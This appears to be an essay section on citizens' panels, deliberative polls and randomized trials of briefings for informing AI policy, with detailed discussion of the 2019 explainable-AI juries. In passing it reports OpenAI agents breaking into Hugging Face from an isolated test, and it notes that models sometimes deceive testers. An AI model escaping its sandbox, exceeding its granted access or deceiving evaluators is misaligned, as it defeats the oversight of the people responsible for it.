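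Researchers have also run trials with legislators. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* describes a trial on child and family policy that randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to a programme connecting them with researchers or to a control group. Offices in the programme later reported valuing research more for understanding issues, although people may say this to please researchers who have helped them. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues measured state legislators' use of research in public discourse, which does not depend on self-reports.

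### A trial of AI briefings

A similar trial could test whether AI briefings improve understanding. ControlAI held about ten meetings a month in the UK, so some parliamentarians had to wait anyway, and a lottery could decide who waits. Everyone who accepts a meeting would take a short quiz, then half would have their briefing within two weeks and the other half after three months. Everyone would take another quiz just before the second half had their briefings. The difference between the two halves' scores would show how much parliamentarians learned from the briefings, because both halves would have had the same three months of AI news.

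The quiz should ask questions whose answers both supporters and opponents of a ban accept:

| Question | Agreed answer |
|---|---|
| When a model deceives a tester, did an engineer usually program it to? | No |
| Can a company shut down a model that runs only on its own servers? | Yes |
| Can a company recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded? | No |
| Can filters block some harmful requests? | Yes |
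| Does an accepted test exist that shows a frontier model to be safe overall? | No |
| Do specialists agree on when superintelligence will arrive? | No |

The last question would help show whether a briefing had made a disputed forecast sound settled. The quiz should also ask how confident people are in each answer, because a briefing that makes them more confident but no more accurate has done harm.

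A second lottery would assign half of the participants to hear from a campaigner alone and the other half to hear from the campaigner and a sceptic, such as a computer scientist who expects AI to change the world slowly. Each briefer would have the same amount of time and could check the other's factual claims beforehand. Both groups would then receive the same request to sign the statement. If far fewer people signed after hearing both sides, that would suggest the current success rate depends partly on the absence of an opponent. If about as many signed, ControlAI would have much stronger evidence than it has now.

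Ten meetings a month for 16 months would provide 160 participants, or 80 on each side of both comparisons. That would usually be enough to detect a difference of about nine points out of 100 in average quiz scores, if individual scores typically vary by about 20 points. For signatures, it would be enough to detect only a large difference, such as 50% against 28%. A trial across several countries could detect smaller differences. ControlAI already works in Canada, Germany and the US, and Andrea reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in total by March 2026.

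Two problems would be difficult to avoid. Parliamentarians on the waiting list might learn from colleagues who had already been briefed, which would make the measured effect too small. The organisers could reduce this by putting close colleagues on the waiting list together. Politicians may also refuse to take a quiz that could embarrass them. The researchers would have to keep individual scores secret, even from the briefers, and publish only averages. Some politicians would still refuse, so the results would apply only to those willing to take the quiz.

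## Citizens' panels that learn before they decide

Members of a citizens' panel usually hear several sides, often over several days, and then have to make a recommendation, whereas a lawmaker at a ControlAI briefing hears one side for 45 minutes. Organizers hope that people who start out knowing little about AI can learn enough about one question to judge it sensibly.

A citizens' jury has a dozen or two members and a citizens' assembly often has 50 or more. A deliberative poll gathers hundreds of people and surveys them before and after. Most panels go through the same steps:

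1. Organisers choose members by lot, then adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population in age, education and so on.
2. Everyone receives briefing material that is supposed to be balanced.
3. Witnesses present evidence and members question them.
4. Members discuss the question in small groups, with a facilitator.
5. They vote, write a report, or both.

Panel members are meant to gain the technical knowledge they lack from the briefing material and from questioning witnesses. The lottery makes the group representative, and discussion helps members weigh what they have heard, but members can't learn from either whether a safeguard works. If the briefing gets a technical point wrong, they could discuss it at length without noticing the error.

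### Two juries on explainable AI

In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions "even if that results in less accurate decisions". *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account. A patient-safety research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, sponsored the juries. According to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed citizens' juries in the 1970s and helped to run these two, the sponsors wanted to learn how people weigh accuracy against explanation.

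The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, rather than choosing them by lot. They picked 36 of 451 applicants to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and also tried to match national opinion on automated decisions. Each juror received £500, plus £25 for expenses. People who read job adverts and have a free week may still be unusual in ways this matching misses.

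The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and predicting whether an offender would reoffend. For each use they chose between three systems:

| Votes (of 36) | System A: full explanation, less accurate than human experts | System B: partial explanation, as accurate as experts | System C: no explanation, more accurate than experts |
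|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For medical decisions, the jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. For recruitment, they cared less about accuracy because they doubted there was a single best person for a job. They cared more about feedback that would help a rejected applicant improve. They argued most passionately about criminal justice. Some doubted AI could predict reoffending at all, and others thought an explanation would help an offender change.

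The two juries voted alike except on recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split evenly between the systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 chose B. The medical results are clear even with just 36 jurors, but the 15 to 13 vote on criminal justice is practically a tie.

Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the witnesses also differed between uses. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two uses, jurors heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. A rejected job applicant might have made the case for explanation more vivid, so the gap between jurors' preferences for medicine and recruitment could be even larger than the votes suggest.

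Doctors seem to want explanations more than the jurors did. In a survey of 170 physicians, 88% preferred explainable AI. But nobody asked them to give up accuracy for it, and almost anyone will choose an explanation when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

### The option nobody offered

The jurors could not choose a system that was both fully explainable and as accurate as the best, because the briefing assumed that none existed. Specialists dispute that assumption.

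Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that more accurate models are necessarily harder to understand. Her best-known paper on the subject appeared in May 2019, three months after the juries met, though an early version had been online since November 2018. She argues that when data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age, blood group or number of convictions, simple and complex methods are usually about equally accurate. Many different models tend to fit such data almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough for a person to read. A readable model also helps people find mistakes in the data, which can make the next version more accurate.

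One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to predict reoffending. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues used Florida records to train a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS, though both were wrong in roughly a third of cases.

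Rudin's case is weaker for images, sound and text, where complex neural networks have far outperformed simple rules. She thinks researchers can build readable networks for images too, and her group has built some. But nobody has made a readable model that matches a frontier language model. She also accepts that finding a good simple model can take more work.

So the assumption in the briefing was probably more accurate for some of the jurors' decisions than for others:

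| Use | Typical data | Is the trade-off likely to be real? | Jurors who gave up some or all of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Brain scans | Quite likely | 36 |
| Kidney transplant | Blood group, tissue type, age, medical history | Doubtful | 35 |
| Recruitment | CVs and past hiring records | Unclear | 29 |
| Criminal justice | Age and criminal record | Probably not | 21 |

The kidney vote is the most vulnerable, because all but one of the jurors gave up at least part of the explanation for accuracy that a readable model might have provided anyway. The fully explainable system they turned down was an "expert system", which usually means rules that people write by hand, an approach that peaked in the 1980s. Rudin's models learn their rules from data, and the jurors who rejected the expert system had expressed no opinion on models of that kind.

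Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that simple models sometimes do as well as complex ones. They also chose the accuracy levels to give jurors clear choices, not necessarily to reflect how real systems perform. The results are still useful evidence of people's values, because they show that most of these jurors want an unexplained diagnosis if it really does save more lives. But van der Veer and colleagues also suggest that a general legal right to an explanation may not be in citizens' interests, particularly where explaining a decision makes it less accurate. A legislature that considered only the vote could drop the right for kidney patients without making decisions about them any more accurate.

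Organisers could avoid much of this problem by asking jurors how much accuracy they would give up for a full explanation: none, one percentage point, five or ten. Engineers could then measure the actual difference in accuracy for each use. If the systems were equally accurate, the jurors' answer would still apply, and the hospital would choose the readable one.

The survey study *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* came closer to this by giving people a slider. But it too gave them the premise that, in practice, a more accurate AI is often less explainable. Its agreement with the juries is therefore evidence of how people respond to that premise, not of whether the premise is true.

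### What 1,545 people thought before and after

Deliberative polls can measure changes in opinion much better than a jury of 18. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed the method in the late 1980s, and Democracy Technologies reports that organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

On the last weekend of October 2023, Stanford and Meta held a citizens' panel on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US considered 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should seem human or remember past conversations. They met in small online groups, where software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to talk. Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. Another 1,108 people answered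 the surveys given before and after the discussions without joining them.

| | Participants | Said AI has a positive impact (before → after) | Had used a chatbot (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 78% → 82% | 62% → 74% |
| Germany | 402 | 56% → 61% | 62% → 69% |
| Spain | 414 | 66% → 75% | 64% → 74% |
| United States | 393 | 50% → 54% | 60% → 71% |

Participants became somewhat more positive about AI in every country. This finding compares their own answers before and after the discussions, so it includes any change that would have happened anyway. Many people also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, which may have changed their views as much as the discussions did.

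Participants became more enthusiastic, but also more likely to agree that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the US, though by only 3 in Brazil and 4 in Germany. That statement is close to a factual question, so the increase probably reflects some learning. Most of the other changes are harder to judge. Brazilian participants, for instance, became less likely to think that chatbots spread fake news, which could be a correction or a new mistake.

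The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped to run the forum, reports that participants generally found it effective at raising awareness of ethical guidelines. In all four countries, they rated the event at least 8 out of 10. A test of knowledge is better evidence of learning than either result, because people can enjoy a weekend and feel better informed without having learned much.

Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and weighted the results to match each country's population. But the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people to get 1,545 participants. A third of those interviewed were interested, and 39% of those invited turned up. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas a Pew Research Center survey the following February found that only 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Weighting by age and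 education does not correct for this difference. It matters because people who had not used chatbots were generally more cautious about the proposals, although discussion usually brought the two groups closer together.

### Forums on agents, and an open invitation in California

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's second *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes a later forum on AI agents, which Stanford and Meta held in October 2024. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, and another 1,033 people were in a control group.

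In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India took part in a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

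That condition depends on feasibility. A developer can easily make an agent ask for approval before a payment, but the safeguard works only if the user reads what they approve and the agent cannot act without approval. Eight months after the forum, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a supposedly isolated test. Participants who had accepted riskier uses because of safeguards might have answered differently after this incident, even if their values had not changed.

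California instead opened an online discussion of AI to all residents in May 2026 through its Engaged California programme, which reported in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the most popular themes as holding companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. An open invitation reaches far more people than a panel can, but those who respond choose themselves. One participant wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box". The state could order a company to publish its tests or let researchers study a model, but no company can yet explain fully how its model reaches an answer. A panel with witnesses could have discussed the difference between giving access to a model and explaining its answers.

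### Asking who should do what

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) ask non-specialists to read a short story, written by GPT-4, about a harm that AI might do to the news media in five years' time. The readers then name who could prevent the harm and what each of them should do.

Each person did this for three of ten types of harm, including misinformation, unemployment and addiction, and suggested 12 pairs of actors and actions in total. There were about 48 suggestions for each harm, which implies that around 40 people took the first survey. The researchers removed duplicates and ideas that were not policies, such as asking families to help relatives addicted to AI content, which left 228 pairs. A second group rated their agreement with each pair and the priority it deserved. A language model then turned the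 results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers, and an expert on the team checked whether they were useful.

A ranked list of who should do what could help a lawmaker more than "people are worried about misinformation", which does not suggest a law. But the specialists still had a lot of influence. An expert on the team replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms with others that seemed more suitable for policy, so clickbait and changing job roles were dropped.

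The ratings also leave out feasibility. People might give top priority to "AI companies should label everything their models write", even though companies can't do this well for short texts. Engineers could add a third rating for whether anyone can carry out the action now, what it would cost, and how often it would fail. Lawmakers could then see from the fact sheet which popular ideas they could put into law and which need research first.

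### Interpreters between specialists and everyone else

In *Deciding How to Respond* (2025), Fourie, of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, proposes a process for deciding how to respond to a particular AI system. It brings together five groups: policymakers, people the system affects, its developers, experts who do not work for the developers, and "interpreters", who act as go-betweens.

The interpreters explain the technical side of the system to everyone else and help affected people express their concerns in a form the others can use. The participants then discuss whether the system expands or restricts what people can do in areas such as health, education and work. Afterwards, the interpreters review whether the discussion represented everyone's input fairly. If it did not, the policymakers can reopen the discussion. They publish their decision along with any remaining disagreements.

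An interpreter would need what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a science competently without practising it. For example, when a nurse says the night shift is too busy to check a chatbot's advice, an engineer may hear only a complaint about staffing. An interpreter could point out that the developer's main safeguard depends on somebody checking that advice.

Fourie's framework is a proposal and has no results to assess yet. It also gives interpreters considerable power. If an interpreter tells the group that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, most people present will have no way to know that specialists disagree. In the final review, the interpreters are also partly reviewing their own work. Using two interpreters with different technical views and having someone else do the review would reduce both risks.

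### Can organisers prevent a biased briefing?

The organisers of the 2019 juries took more precautions against bias than most. Three people with relevant knowledge and no stake in the outcome reviewed the scenarios, presentations and questionnaires for bias towards either accuracy or explanation. Some witnesses argued for one side, while others gave a neutral account. The researchers who analysed the jurors' reasons did not help design or run the juries.

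These precautions did not remove the disputed assumption, because they mainly guard against unfairness between two sides. An advocate of accuracy and an advocate of explanation can argue fairly about how to settle a trade-off even if the trade-off does not exist. Outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also vetted the briefing for the 2025 forum on agents. Such reviewers will catch a false premise only if one of them doubts the question itself.

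Organisers could therefore recruit a specialist who thinks the panel is asking the wrong question, either for the oversight group or as a witness. They could also list the briefing's main technical claims on one page and have every witness mark each one true, false or disputed. In 2019, witnesses might have marked the claim "a fully explainable system will be less accurate" differently for brain scans and criminal records, and the jurors could have asked why.

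A large deliberative poll could measure how much a disputed claim affects participants' votes. The organisers would give half the discussion groups a briefing that presents the claim as fact and the other half one that presents it as disputed. With 1,545 participants, they could usually detect a difference of about seven percentage points in the final votes, though it would have to be somewhat larger because people in the same group influence each other. If the final votes were the same in both halves, the verdict would not depend on who was right about the claim.

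### Do the results reach policy?

The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drew on the 2019 juries' findings in their guidance on explaining AI decisions. In it, they tell organisations to consider the context, which fits the jurors' different votes on medicine and criminal justice. The regulator had helped to commission the juries and was already planning guidance, so it had a use for the results.

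Ordinary public consultations often have less effect. Aaronson and Moreno compared an American consultation on AI models that anyone can download with broader ones in Australia and Colombia. They found that none of the three governments advertised its consultation widely or showed much sign of responding to the comments. The mix of respondents also differed. Individuals sent 74% of the American comments but only 36% of the published Australian ones, and 42 of Colombia's 73 responses came from academia. Australia also held meetings and a virtual town hall, which together drew about 550 attendances.

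Aaronson and Moreno treat the small numbers as a failure, noting that less than 1% of each population responded. That standard is very demanding, since 1% of Americans would be more than three million people. A few hundred people chosen by lot could represent the public better than three million volunteers, and officials could read everything they wrote. The more serious problem is that officials did not respond. Carnegie UK's *Rebuilding trust in politics and government in 2026* (2026) warns that people who enjoy taking part can lose their goodwill if nobody acts on their recommendations.

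Whether anyone acts often depends on elected politicians, and many of them have doubts. For Carnegie UK's *Parliamentarians’ perspectives on deliberative democracy* (2026), the polling company Savanta questioned members of the UK's four legislatures in late 2025 about citizens' panels in general, not on AI:

| Legislature (number polled) | Had heard of the idea | Would take part, or had already | Thought it would increase public trust | Thought it would duplicate their work |
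|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons (100) | 69% | 64% | 35% | 45% |
| Scottish Parliament (40) | 84% | 73% | 44% | 26% |
| Welsh Parliament (30) | 76% | 77% | 44% | 17% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly (33) | 56% | 72% | 55% | 36% |

The samples are small, so only the larger differences mean much. MPs were the most sceptical, particularly Conservatives, 60% of whom would not consider taking part. Only 21% of MPs gave the UK government a high score for its capacity to adopt and act on a panel's findings.

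Several politicians objected that panel members are unelected. One Labour MP said of solving entrenched problems, "this is what we elect politicians to do". The objection is strong against a panel that makes binding decisions, but weaker against one that gives advice, since lobbyists and campaigners already do that without a mandate. The worry that panels duplicate politicians' work also seems less serious for AI than for most subjects, because few MPs will spend five days questioning witnesses about whether a safeguard works.

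Carnegie UK, which supports citizens' panels, recommends giving politicians more experience of them. Politicians with experience of panels were generally less likely to think panels duplicate their work, though this may be because those who already like panels are more willing to attend one. In Scotland, however, politicians with experience were slightly less likely than others to think panels increase trust.

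A formal link to a legislature could help. According to King's College London, Belgium's German-speaking community has a permanent citizens' council that can set up assemblies, whose recommendations go to the responsible parliamentary committee. In Brussels, citizens and politicians sit on committees together. The Belgian panels choose citizens by lot, though better-educated people are more likely to accept an invitation. The Institute for Government notes that the UK Parliament, the Scottish government and the Welsh Parliament have commissioned citizens' assemblies, but that the UK government has not.

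### Cost, sponsors and old evidence

Politicians in the Carnegie UK poll most often named resources and procedure as the obstacles to using panels. Payments to the 36 jurors in 2019 came to £18,900, excluding the cost of facilitators, witnesses, recruitment and rooms. That is a lot for a small charity, but far less than the millions that large AI companies spend on lobbying every quarter. Stanford's software moderates discussions without a paid facilitator in each group, which makes forums with hundreds of people more affordable.

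Companies have paid for or organised several of the largest AI panels, and a sponsor can influence a panel through its choice of question, even if it does not alter the briefing. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will sell agents. Participants who thought agents were not yet safe enough to release could express caution about particular uses, but the guiding questions did not cover whether to delay release.

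Political theorist Hélène Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to influence how fast companies develop frontier AI. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Independence would solve the sponsorship problem but make it harder to get results into policy, because no government would be committed to carrying out the assembly's decisions. The assembly would also need good advice on whether inspectors could verify a slowdown, which specialists disagree about.

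A panel's evidence can also go out of date before anyone uses its report, especially if organisers take a year to recruit members, hold the meetings and publish the results. The 2019 jurors learned that deep learning systems give no explanation. Today's chatbots will explain any answer on request, although the explanation may not match how the model reached it. A new jury would have to consider whether a fluent but unreliable explanation is better than none.

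The jurors' values probably change more slowly than the technology. Organisers could therefore record the technical claims behind each recommendation and note which ones would change it if they proved false. If one of those claims does prove false, organisers could bring the same jurors back for a day to hear the new evidence and vote again. At the 2019 rate of pay, recalling all 36 jurors for a day would cost £3,600 in fees.
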